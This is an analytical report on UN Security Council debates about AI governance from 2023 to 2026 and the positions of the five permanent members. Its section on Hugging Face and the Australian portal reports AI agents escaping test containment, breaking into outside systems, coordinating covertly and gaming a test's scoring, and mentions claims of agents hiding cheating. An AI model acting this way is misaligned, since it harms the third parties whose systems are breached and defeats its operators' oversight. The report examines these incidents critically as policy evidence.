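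Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the French meeting in 2026 that governments must prepare for misuse even if they test every model, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. He wanted stronger cyber defences and better protection for infrastructure and the financial system. Testing can reveal that a model is good at finding flaws in software, but a developer can't simply remove that skill, because the people who repair software need it too.

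### Terrorist propaganda and recruitment

The Council gets its most regular information on this subject from counter-terrorism briefings, not from its meetings on AI. On 4 February 2026 Alexandre Zouev, the acting head of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, presented the Secretary-General's latest report on ISIL, also known as Islamic State or Da'esh (S/2026/57). He said that AI and other technologies increasingly fuel radicalisation and recruitment, particularly of children and young people (United Nations, *Terrorists' Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability*, 2026). Speakers at the briefing also mentioned cryptocurrencies, cyber tools, drones and commercial satellite links, which give the group cheap and secure communications.

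The UN summary of the briefing has no figures on how much of the recruitment involves AI. A recruiter who once wrote to ten teenagers could now use a chatbot to write to thousands in their own languages, but nobody at the meeting said how many of the teenagers contacted this way join.

Members also responded to different parts of the briefing. Latvia wanted more education and media literacy. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, also speaking for Somalia and Liberia, asked for technical help so that African states could detect digital threats themselves. Russia was more concerned about satellite terminals such as Starlink than about AI.

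At the later debates, some governments worried more about weapons than propaganda. Saudi Arabia's envoy, Fares Al-Otaibi, warned in November 2026 that terrorist organisations could use new technologies to build their military capabilities, as Arab News' *Saudi Arabia calls for continued human oversight over AI advances at UN* reports. Yemen had made a similar point in 2025, citing Houthi attacks on ships in the Red Sea. Those attacks mainly used missiles and drones, so the example is little evidence about AI.

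### Disinformation in conflict

Guterres told the 2025 debate that deepfakes threatened peace processes, humanitarian access and elections, and that fabricated audio and video could set off a diplomatic crisis. David Lammy, speaking for Britain, feared "artificial intelligence-powered chat bots stirring conflict", according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*. In November 2026 Guterres said that AI had accelerated the spread of false information, Javan Online reports.

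In March 2022, a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. It was crude, Zelensky quickly denied it, and the soldiers kept fighting. A better forgery, released while a government's communications were down, might do more harm.

The UN News report on the November debate, which Global Issues republished, made a much stronger claim than Guterres did, describing disinformation as "fuelling record levels of conflict". This claim is also harder to support. False stories can spread faster than before without causing more wars, and radio stations in Rwanda incited mass killing in 1994 without any AI.

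### How loss of control reached the Council

At the first meeting, in July 2023, it was mostly the invited experts who discussed loss of control. One of them, Yi Zeng, said AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term, according to the verbatim record. He argued that nobody had given a future superintelligence any practical reason to protect people. Among the permanent members, China said AI must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against governments using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Britain did not mention loss of control in its three questions to members.

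Bengio gave the subject much more time in 2025, and Guatemala proposed limits on AI that improves or copies itself. But most of the more than eighty speakers at that debate were more interested in weapons, access or the UN's own work. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the French meeting of September 2026 was the first that the Council devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The incidents of that summer caused most of this shift in attention, as Bengio's two speeches show.

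### Bengio's argument in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 he argued roughly as follows:

1. AI is improving fast. If the trend continues, some systems could surpass most people at most mental tasks in five to ten years. Progress could speed up further as companies use AI to do AI research.
2. Scientists do not know how to design AI that will always follow instructions and never harm people.
3. If systems become more capable than people before scientists solve this, they could end up operating irreversibly outside anyone's control.
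4. That would put all of humanity at risk, so governments should plan for it even if it is unlikely.

Bengio acknowledged that the first step was a projection. For the second, he cited cases in which chatbots had endangered people in mental health crises, and an OpenAI study which concluded that AI models built on currently known designs will always make some things up. These are good examples of unreliable software, but not of software that evades its operators, so the third step had little direct evidence behind it in 2025.

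The fourth step is arithmetic. A 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of losing eight billion lives is as bad, on average, as 80 million certain deaths. But this reasoning could justify almost any precaution against any imaginable disaster, so it is persuasive only if there is some reason to think the chance is not close to zero.

In 2026 Bengio told the Council that AI agents from leading companies had already escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating, all against instructions. He said the companies admitted that their products posed catastrophic risks, but had no convincing technical solution and were making the systems more powerful anyway. He granted that the future "remains uncertain and debated". He said he understood why many people suspected a "marketing stunt", but that many independent experts had confirmed the behaviour.

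The speech did not explain how misbehaving software could threaten humanity, but Bengio had described this to the news agency AFP the week before, in The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He said agents might become able to enter any company's systems, and might also build relationships with individuals and persuade them to act in the agents' interest. Later, AI might not need people to act in the physical world, and "one extreme could be the destruction of humanity". He stressed that this was an extreme, and said that shutting down a banking system would already be very serious.

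The bank is a better example for the Council than extinction, which would take several further developments that nobody has observed. The bank example requires only that agents get somewhat better at what they did in 2026.

### How Amodei and Altman described the danger

Amodei was mainly concerned about speed. He said that capabilities might accelerate beyond developers' ability to control them, and that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. He and Bengio differ most over his promise to slow down, which assumes that a company with enough time can learn how to make its systems safe and can tell when it has succeeded. Bengio says no company has a convincing method.

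Sam Altman told the Council that AI systems could "move faster than our institutions" and make decisions that people no longer understand or control, as dpa-AFX (2026) reports. People can lose control in this way even if no AI system escapes. Suppose a country lets an AI system run its electricity grid, and the system does it so well that the engineers who used to run the grid retire. Ten years later, nobody can check the system's decisions or take over from it. All the briefers asked for incident reports, but these would not reveal the problem because no incident would have occurred.

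Altman called some of his colleagues' statements "so dystopian that they sound like the plot of bad science-fiction movies", but he still asked for "extreme care".

The suspicion of a marketing stunt is reasonable, since a warning that a product may soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity also advertises the product. A company's admission of a particular break-in deserves more trust than a general warning because it can drive away customers and lead to an investigation.

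### What happened to Hugging Face and the Australian portal

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their isolated test environments during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company's timeline lists about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

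Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found out four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible.

Stanciuc lists other cases. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes software to programmers. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

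The Indian Express reports that in the Australian case, which Anthony Albanese disclosed on the day of the French meeting, the OpenAI agent accessed both public and non-public files on a government website. A report linked in iTnews' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks* (2026) identifies the site as a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait, milyen veszélyeket rejtenek* (2026), OpenAI informed the government by writing to a general e-mail address. Whether this was loss of control depends on what OpenAI had told the agent to do and whether its staff could have stopped it in time.

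The Hugging Face case is good evidence that large numbers of agents can act against their operators' intentions outside a laboratory, and can do so for days before the operator understands what has happened. It supports the second step of Bengio's 2025 argument far better than the examples he had then.

The UN's scientific panel on AI drew a similar conclusion in a brief it published the week of the meeting. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a goal that differs from what people want, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio said that all three had come together that summer. He co-chairs the panel, so its brief and his speech to the Council are not independent opinions.

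The panel also noted that although people eventually stopped the attack, this does not guarantee that they can reliably control agents today. That is correct, but the attack is also not an example of the irreversible loss of control in Bengio's third step, because people stopped it.

The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and Hindustan Times suggests that OpenAI had deliberately limited their safeguards. An attack on the wrong computers is less surprising from software that a company has told to attack computers than from a customer service program. But OpenAI knew it was testing something dangerous, and its containment still failed.

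Hindustan Times reports that the agents were looking for answers to the test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. In either case they were trying to get a better result, which is poor evidence that they were seeking power. But their behavior does suggest that an agent can cause serious trouble without a hostile purpose, and companies routinely give their agents ordinary goals like this one.

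It is too early to say whether agents are becoming less reliable. Companies run many more of them than a year ago and look harder for incidents, so the number of known cases would probably rise even if each agent had become somewhat safer.

### Who doubts the danger?

The United States was the bluntest sceptic in 2025. Its representative told the Council that "ideological fixations" on matters including "so-called 'existential risks'" were dangers to progress. He argued that broad regulation stifles innovation and concentrates AI in fewer hands, making its use for "tyranny and conquest" more likely. But this argument is about the harm regulation does, which could be serious even if existential risks are real.

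A year later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" and that rapid progress was no reason to press pause, as 尚 and 谭 report. He did not repeat the word "ideological" in his reported remarks. Governments do regulate things they don't fully understand. For example, regulators approve general anaesthetics on the basis of trials, although scientists still cannot explain exactly how the drugs work. If nobody understands how an AI system works, that is also a reason for its developer to be careful.

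Outside the Council, Donald Trump went further. He has called AI risks a "hoax", and he told the General Assembly that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had said global warming would kill everyone in 12 years, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Climate scientists made no such prediction. The 12-year figure probably comes from a 2018 UN report on how much countries had to cut emissions by 2030.

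Clément Delangue of Hugging Face is harder to dismiss, because his company was the victim. His complaint about fear-based accounts of AI has some merit when it comes to their language. Bengio used or came close to using the words "escaped", "cheating" and "hide", which suggest that the software was plotting to get free. Saying that software carried out thousands of unauthorised actions on another company's servers avoids that suggestion and is still alarming.

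Delangue thought unequal access to powerful AI was a greater risk, and several members shared that concern. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the Congolese foreign minister, told the French meeting that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", or accept standards they had little part in writing. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said AI should not become a "game for rich countries and the rich", according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重* (2026).

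Slowing AI down has economic drawbacks for these governments. The International Monetary Fund said in July 2026 that AI could, in the right circumstances, add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years, according to The Straits Times. A licence that only the richest developers could obtain might also protect their lead. Yet poorer countries have their own reasons to fear runaway agents. Hugging Face had engineers and an AI model to help defend itself, and many government offices have neither.

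Pakistan, an elected member of the Security Council in 2026, told the General Assembly that it supported calls to pace the development of frontier AI, but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*).

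## Where do the five permanent members disagree?

The five disagree most about who should govern AI. In September 2026 the United States told the Council that each country should write its own rules, while Britain, China and France asked for rules agreed between countries. Russia also prefers national control, but it wants the UN as a whole to coordinate. Any of the five can veto a binding measure, so these differences could block one.

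The five permanent members disagree about whether the Council should deal with AI at all and about which danger is greatest, and they split differently on each question. The table shows each member's position as of autumn 2026.

| State | Should the Council deal with AI? | Who should govern AI? | What is the chief danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | It can share good practice but should not make rules | Each country, through its own laws | Global controls that slow the technology down |
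| China | Yes, it has an "indispensable" role | All governments by consensus, with the UN at the centre | AI that escapes human control, and a few powers that monopolise it |
| Russia | Only within narrow limits | Each state at home, with talks open to all governments | An unchecked race, and Western rules for everyone else |
| Britain | Yes, it should stay ahead of new threats | Elected governments, under one set of global standards | AI that improves itself beyond human control |
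| France | Yes, where it can add something within its mandate | States together, through rules agreed in the UN | Abilities that grow faster than anyone can check them |

The last column involves some judgement, because governments tend to list many dangers without ranking them. Britain and France have changed their positions most on the danger, while the United States has changed its position most on who should govern AI.

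### The United States: from drafting texts to rejecting them

In July 2023 the United States treated AI as ordinary Council business. Its delegate welcomed the British meeting and warned about censorship and repression. The Biden administration was also drafting its own international texts on AI.

When Antony Blinken chaired the Council's meeting in December 2024, Kariuki, representing an ally, thanked him for American leadership in AI governance in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*. Kariuki also mentioned the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. Open disagreement seems to have been limited. Digital Watch's report on the session, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), counts 24 arguments from 19 speakers but only two points of difference.

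Donald Trump took office a month later. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that the United States rejected central control of AI by international bodies. He wanted countries to rely on the "independence and sovereignty of nations" and on cooperation between statesmen, according to the United Nations transcript. He also promoted a programme to export complete packages of American AI technology and said he wanted American AI to become the world's "gold standard".

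Kratsios repeated the message at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried a year earlier to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Common Dreams reported at the time that India hoped more than 80 countries would endorse the summit's declaration, but that the United States apparently would not.

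At the French meeting in September 2026, Kratsios extended his objection to the discussion itself, saying that dialogue in the Council and elsewhere "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX. But he thought the Council and similar bodies could help countries share good practice and build their own expertise, as The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports. In June, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, had said that officials were still talking with allies about a joint response to certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* (2026).

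The United States defends this position on grounds of self-government. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports that Kratsios told the Council that Americans' elected representatives would make the rules for Americans, and that other countries should do the same for their own people. This is a serious argument because voters can't remove an international regulator the way they can remove a legislator.

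The argument for leaving regulation to each country is weaker when one country's AI does harm in another. Australia's parliament can punish a company whose AI agent enters an Australian government website, but it can't easily inspect the model in California beforehand. It has to rely on American rules, and Trump has argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific laws, according to The Indian Express. If Congress agrees with him, national regulation may leave most frontier developers with few rules.

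The United States also has an interest in this position. Its companies lead the field, so shared limits would probably restrict them first. Countries that buy American systems will tend to adopt American standards without a treaty. Nextgov reports that the White House wants to shape global norms by keeping the country's technological lead.

The American position changed because a new administration took a different view of regulation and international bodies, not because the country's commercial interests changed. American companies also led in AI in 2023 and 2024, when their government was drafting resolutions on AI and convening the Council. A later president could change the position again even if those interests stayed the same.

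### China: regulation, and a complaint about American power

China's position has changed much less. Since the first meeting, in 2023, China has warned about losing control of AI and complained about American power. Its ambassador at the time, Zhang Jun, said that AI must not become a "runaway horse" and accused some developed countries of seeking technological hegemony and building exclusive clubs.

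In September 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice-minister, called the Council's role in advancing AI governance "indispensable". No other permanent member put it so strongly that day. But the tasks he had in mind were more modest: exploring uses of AI in peacekeeping and peacebuilding, and paying attention to terrorists, extremists and criminal networks who might misuse it. He expected governments to write the general rules elsewhere in the UN, by broad consensus.

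Ma also criticised countries that cut supply chains and put up "high fences around a small yard". American officials had used a similar phrase to describe strict controls on a few key technologies, such as the advanced chips that AI developers need. He asked governments not to define national security too broadly, and promised 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy for developing countries.

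Fu Cong, China's current ambassador, called more urgently for regulation in September 2026. He wanted a global system of governance "as soon as possible", with technical standards, better laws and a way to respond to emergencies, according to the Russian technology site CNews, citing Politico. He told large technology companies to accept legal regulation and public oversight. He also said certain major powers were using monopoly in a "quest for digital hegemony", dpa-AFX reports. He did not name the United States, but he spoke a day after Trump boasted to the General Assembly about the American lead.

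China says its principle is equality between countries. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Fu said that every state has the right to choose its own AI technologies, products and services. He also wanted more open-source development. Many poorer governments want the same things, and they were demanding a larger share of AI before the present rivalry between Washington and Beijing began.

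These demands would also help Chinese companies. A country free to choose its supplier may choose a Chinese one, and The Indian Express notes that Chinese AI products have gained users abroad partly because they cost less. A norm against technological barriers would make American export controls harder to defend. China already regulates algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content, so international rules of that kind would add little to what its companies already have to do.

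China's call for regulation deserves to be taken seriously, but inspections to check whether its own developers comply would be harder for it to accept. Ma did not offer to let outsiders examine Chinese models, and no such offer appears in press accounts of Fu's speech. A system "based on consensus" would also let China block any inspection it disliked.

### Russia: the UN, but not the Security Council

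Russia has held the most consistent position of the five. In 2023 it doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI. In September 2025 its delegate said he found it difficult to see how "the generic topic of artificial intelligence" fits a body with a mandate for international peace and security. He also said that Western states have too many seats on the Council and might use them to impose rules that preserve their technological lead.

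The figures partly support him. Six of the fifteen members at the time (Britain, Denmark, France, Greece, Slovenia and the United States) belonged to NATO. That was 40 per cent of the Council, whereas NATO's 32 members make up about 17 per cent of the UN. But six members can't pass a resolution by themselves, and they can't override a Russian veto. Only the five permanent members have a veto, so an elected member or a state outside the Council has a stronger case for complaining about the imbalance than Russia does.

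Russia's delegate asked the others not to "project" this view onto the UN as a whole. He supported a coordinating role for the organisation and welcomed its new scientific panel and global dialogue on AI. He preferred to address AI-enabled cyberattacks in the permanent successor to the General Assembly's working group on digital security, where every state can take part. Russia also put forward its own General Assembly resolution on AI in November 2026, which fits this preference.

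He was much harsher about the summits that Western governments and South Korea organised outside the UN, at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. He called the summits on responsible military AI "destructive" and asked who would decide which uses were responsible. The question is fair, but his example was weak. He said most developing countries had not been invited to Seoul in 2024, but more than 90 governments attended the summit on military AI there.

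Russia acknowledges that AI is dangerous but does not want the Council to do anything about the risks. The same delegate warned that a race to build an unknown and uncontrolled technology could pose "an existential risk to humanity's future". Russia's view of the possible harm is therefore closer to Yoshua Bengio's than to that of the United States, which had dismissed such risks minutes earlier.

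At the French meeting in 2026, Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. 尚 and 谭 report that he also said international talks should be inclusive, based on consensus and held between governments. The last condition amounted to a criticism of the meeting, where none of the invited speakers represented a government.

Vasily Nebenzya, Russia's ambassador, spoke at Latvia's debate on conflict resolution two months later. TASS reports that he called the foundations of international security, including the UN Charter and humanitarian law, "as relevant as ever". He also said that no form of AI can replace people in building trust between the parties to a conflict, and most governments would agree with that. But if the foundations are sound, there is less reason to add new rules, and Russia had helped to weaken the text on autonomous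 weapons in Geneva only days before.

Russia presents its position as a defence of equality between states. The October vote on autonomous weapons is a good test of this because every UN member could take part. Russia voted against negotiations that a large majority wanted. It therefore seems to use "inclusive" to mean a process in which every state can participate but Russia can still block a decision.

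Discussing AI in technical meetings instead of the Council has practical advantages for Russia. A state that blocks consensus in a technical meeting attracts less attention than one that vetoes a Council resolution. Russia also can't veto a decision to hold a Council debate, where other governments can criticise its conduct in Ukraine. Its AI companies are well behind American and Chinese ones, so it has reason to fear rules that the United States and China write. These reasons are inferred from Russia's situation, and its diplomats have not given them to the Council.

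### Britain and France: two routes to international rules

Britain has wanted international rules on AI since it brought the subject to the Council. IET's *UN officials call for AI regulation during Security Council meeting* quotes James Cleverly in 2023 on the "need to shape the global governance of transformative technologies". He wanted the widest possible coalition "from all sectors", meaning companies as well as governments. In *The UK is committed to ensuring that technological progress serves*, Woodward later told a meeting on scientific developments that the Council had to stay ahead of emerging threats. She also worried that AI, neurotechnology and engineering biology could compound one another's risks.

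David Lammy put less emphasis on rules in September 2025. He told the Council that superintelligence was on the horizon. He welcomed work on new safeguards but said the only way forward was "resilience", meaning that people learn to use AI and build it safely into society. He did not include AI escaping human control among the dangers he listed.

A year later Britain's Ed Miliband called for rigorous tests of frontier models and a way to assure governments that developers had built them safely, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. He said leading companies had promised to let governments see and assess what they were doing, and that both governments and companies should follow through. He also said Britain would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards".

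By the end of November, loss of control had become its main concern. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He called for urgent agreement on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
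- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. All five permanent members belong to the G20, so Britain can still negotiate there with China, Russia and the United States. But the G20 also works by consensus, and most of the smaller countries that spoke at the South Korean debate have no seat of their own. Britain made a similar choice in 2023 with its Bletchley Park summit.

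Burnham says elected governments should make the fundamental decisions about AI. He is also open about what Britain hopes to gain. *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*, in the Otago Daily Times, describes his plan as a bid to rebuild the country's diplomatic status, with Britain as an "honest broker" between the larger powers. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, would gain influence if other countries adopted its methods. Burnham's office also said it expects Britain to have "full and total visibility" of new frontier models, which is more than most countries could demand.

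Britain can't assume that the United States will help. Yvette Cooper, as foreign secretary, argued in an essay that Britain should expect less from Washington, according to The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*. The article also suggests a domestic motive, because politicians were competing for posts in a likely Burnham government.

France wants the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. In September 2025 its delegate said that the Council had "a specific role to play" on AI, provided it stuck to matters within its mandate, such as conflict prevention and peacekeeping. He worried that rival sets of rules would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. He warned mainly of disinformation, cyberattacks and weapons that might break humanitarian law.

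Jean-Noël Barrot took a broader position a year later. According to 尚 and 谭, he told the French meeting that AI's abilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen safeguards and oversight, and set up a global mechanism to govern AI. These proposals go well beyond the Council's usual work on particular conflicts.

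France says that AI rules should rest on international law and human rights and that all countries should help make them. Wider rules would also serve its own interests. France is putting the European Union's AI law into effect, and wider rules would make European developers less likely to bear costs that their rivals avoid in other markets. France also has more influence in the Council, where it has a veto, than its share of the AI industry would give it elsewhere.

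### Who could agree with whom?

The five permanent members divide differently depending on the issue. The United States and Russia both want states to control AI at home. But Russia supports the UN's global dialogue on AI, while the United States opposed it on the eve of its launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Britain, China and France all want international rules, but France wants those rules to respect fundamental rights, while Ma, speaking for China, asked governments to "avoid drawing ideological lines". If states negotiate what developers may let AI say or do to citizens, China could soon split from Britain and France.

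Suppose a draft says that people must remain in control of AI. Britain, China, France and Russia have all said something close to this, and the United States could probably accept it if each state enforced it at home. If the sponsors added a requirement that developers let independent experts test their models, Britain would be pleased, but China and Russia would want to know who chooses the experts. If the draft also created an international body to check the results, the United States would almost certainly object.

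The five permanent members can agree on a text most easily when it leaves out who should govern AI. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a Council statement that did not directly address members' positions on governance. It argues that this ambiguity lets interested members monitor AI's effects on security without first settling the dispute.

### The American–Chinese dialogue

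The day after the French meeting, Trump hosted Chinese President Xi Jinping at the White House for talks on trade and security that also covered AI. Xi said both countries were responsible for keeping the technology under human control and making it serve the public, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

On 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean the most advanced AI. In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The difference in name may not matter much, but officials will need to agree on which systems and incidents the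 channel covers.

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Leaders can evidently settle a narrow point that their officials can't, but a regular dialogue may not produce more.

A dialogue between the United States and China suits the American position because it creates no international body and gives other countries no say. It fits less well with China's demand that all countries share in governing AI. But it has a clear practical use, because companies in the two countries build most frontier systems. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. A Council meeting would take longer to arrange, and both governments would have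 to speak in public.

Other countries get little from such a call. Australia waited weeks to hear from OpenAI about the agent in its health data portal, and a line between Washington and Beijing would not have shortened the wait. Through that line, a third country would learn that an agent had escaped only if one of the two governments passed on the warning.

The September talks produced the channel, the dialogue and a plan for another exchange by November. It is unclear whether that exchange took place on time, or whether either government has used the channel to report an incident.

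## Which texts and bodies have come out of the debates?

By December 2026 the Council appears to have adopted no resolution or presidential statement devoted to AI. It has adopted a presidential statement on scientific developments in general, a resolution on digital threats to children in war, and texts on other subjects that include passages on technology. Ten of its members have also started an informal expert group.

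The table lists the Council's formal meetings since July 2023 on AI and other new technology, including meetings on cyberattacks. It leaves out meetings about a single incident, such as the exploding pagers in Lebanon in September 2024. It also leaves out an American briefing in March 2026 on the minerals needed for AI hardware.

| Date | Presidency | Subject and format | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
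| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | AI; briefing | No text |
| 20 June 2024 | South Korea | Threats in cyberspace; open debate | No text |
| 21 October 2024 | Switzerland | Scientific developments; briefing | Presidential statement S/PRST/2024/6 |
| 8 November 2024 | United Kingdom | Ransomware attacks on hospitals; briefing | No text |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | AI; briefing | No text |
| 24–26 September 2025 | South Korea | AI; open debate | No text |
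| March 2026 | United States | Children, technology and education in conflict; formal meeting | No text |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Dangers of frontier AI; briefing | No text reported |
| October 2026 | Greece | Digital threats to children in conflict; vote | Resolution 2832 |
| 29 October 2026 | Greece | Technology and maritime security; open debate | No text reported |
| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | Technology and conflict resolution; open debate | No text reported |

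Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change*, dated 27 March 2026, counted one Council text on technology as a subject in its own right, the Swiss statement of 2024. The evidence is weaker after that date. For autumn 2026 it is mostly press accounts, which describe speeches but mention no agreed text on AI.

Nobody seems to have negotiated a text on AI either. Security Council Report wrote in March of "future efforts" to get one, which suggests no attempt had gone far by then. A government could still have shown others a draft in private and then dropped it, as Estonia did with a text on cybersecurity in 2021.

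### The statement of October 2024

Switzerland wrote S/PRST/2024/6, and its foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, chaired the meeting that adopted it. The meeting covered science as a whole, and two of the four invited experts worked on paralysis. According to the United Nations' *At Security Council Briefing, Experts Voice Concern over Impact of Scientific Developments* (2024), the neurosurgeon Jocelyne Bloch described implants that record a patient's brain signals, decode them with AI and stimulate the spinal cord so that the patient can walk. Cassis said neurotechnology would soon improve soldiers' precision, endurance and tolerance of pain. Ecuador's delegate warned of "brain hacking".

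The Council affirms in the statement that scientific developments must be consistent with international law, including the UN Charter. It recognises that science can help the UN's work, and that advances in separate fields can combine to produce new capabilities faster, which brings both promise and risks for peace. It also stresses cooperation, help for countries with less expertise, and the need to narrow the technological gap between countries.

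The Council's one promise about its own conduct is to "take into account scientific advances more systematically", but only where appropriate, within its mandate, and where the advances affect international peace and security.

Earlier drafts apparently went further. According to Security Council Report, the negotiators removed:

- encouragement for the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances, where appropriate, in his reports on conflicts before the Council
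- references to expert advice and to partnerships with scientists, which would have given the Council better evidence
- a mention of peace operations, early warning and conflict prevention as areas where the Council would take science into account
- the word "anticipate", although the meeting's title was "Anticipating the impact of scientific developments on international peace and security"

The passage on the Secretary-General's reports was probably the greatest loss. He already reports to the Council on many conflicts at fixed intervals. If those reports had regularly covered new technology, members would have received the information whether or not a presidency chose to hold a debate. The adopted version requires no reporting and sets no deadline for the Council to show that it has become more systematic.

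These cuts also help explain why all fifteen members could accept the statement. It required nothing of them and created no body that might later make requests of them. Algeria and Sierra Leone had spoken at the meeting about unequal access to science, and the statement includes a passage on that. Members who prefer the General Assembly as the forum for AI could point to the paragraph in which the Council takes note of the Assembly's work.

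Russia's delegate still complained at the meeting that the Council "should not encroach" on the General Assembly's peacekeeping committee, and said it was not the Council's job to discuss "a new generation of soldiers". Security Council Report does not name the member that had the reference to peace operations removed, but Russia is the most likely candidate, given its speech.

Switzerland did not want the Council to write rules. Four months earlier, at the debate on cyberspace, its delegate had said that developing "rules of behaviour or agreements" was up to the General Assembly and the expert groups it appoints. The members therefore did not have to settle who should govern AI, the question that divides them most. It also helped that the Biden administration was still in office.

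The statement has had little visible effect on the Council's routine work. Seventeen months later, Security Council Report concluded that the Council's engagement with technology was still "limited, fragmented, and politically contested". But governments can quote an agreed sentence from the statement when they ask the Council to do more, and Security Council Report quoted it to support its own proposals.

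### Technology in texts on other subjects

The Council more often deals with technology in a sentence or two of a text on something else. The following passages are broad enough to cover AI, though the words quoted do not name it:

- Resolution 2734 of 2024, on sanctions against ISIL and Al-Qaida, extends earlier language about terrorists' use of the internet to "other new and emerging technologies". The Council reaffirmed that measures against such use should respect international law, including human rights.
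- In resolution 2518 of 2020, on the safety of peacekeepers, which Ecuador invoked at the first AI debate, the Council took note of the Secretary-General's work on a strategy for using new technologies in missions.
- In a presidential statement of August 2021 (S/PRST/2021/17), the Council recognised that technology could be a "force multiplier" for peacekeeping, because better data can improve early warning and speed up decisions.

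The Council has also written online disinformation into the mandates of several peace missions. In 2024 surveys, 44 per cent of personnel in the four largest peacekeeping missions reported a visible increase in false or misleading content. A mission that has to monitor and answer such content will also deal with AI-made videos, whether or not its mandate mentions AI.

Such general wording stays usable when the technology changes, but a government can later deny that it meant AI. Even general wording can be hard to agree on. Members reportedly argued over the passage on new technology in the terrorism statement they prepared for September 2026.

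Resolution 2832, which Greece drafted and all fifteen members voted for in October 2026, contains much more detail. HuffPost Greece's *ΟΗΕ: Ομόφωνα εγκρίθηκε στο Συμβούλιο Ασφαλείας ελληνικό ψήφισμα* (2026) reports that the Council expressed deep concern about the use of social networks, gaming platforms and encrypted messages to recruit, abduct or rape children in armed conflicts. The Council called for an immediate end to the unlawful recruitment of children, including by digital means, and asked states to include digital risks in their child protection systems. It also encouraged measures to make technology companies design safer products.

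Greece's ambassador, Aglaia Balta, told the Council that recruitment through a smartphone is still recruitment. UA.News' *UN Security Council adopts resolution on digital threats to children* reports her saying that the resolution strengthened the existing protection system to cover violations by any means. The resolution would apply if a militia used a chatbot to befriend a fourteen-year-old and talk him into joining, although HuffPost Greece doesn't mention any wording on AI in the resolution.

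The reported provisions are only recommendations, so they add few if any new legal duties. The vote is still the best evidence that the current members can agree on a text about technology. The United States congratulated Greece on the vote, a month after telling the Council that dialogue must not drift towards global governance of AI.

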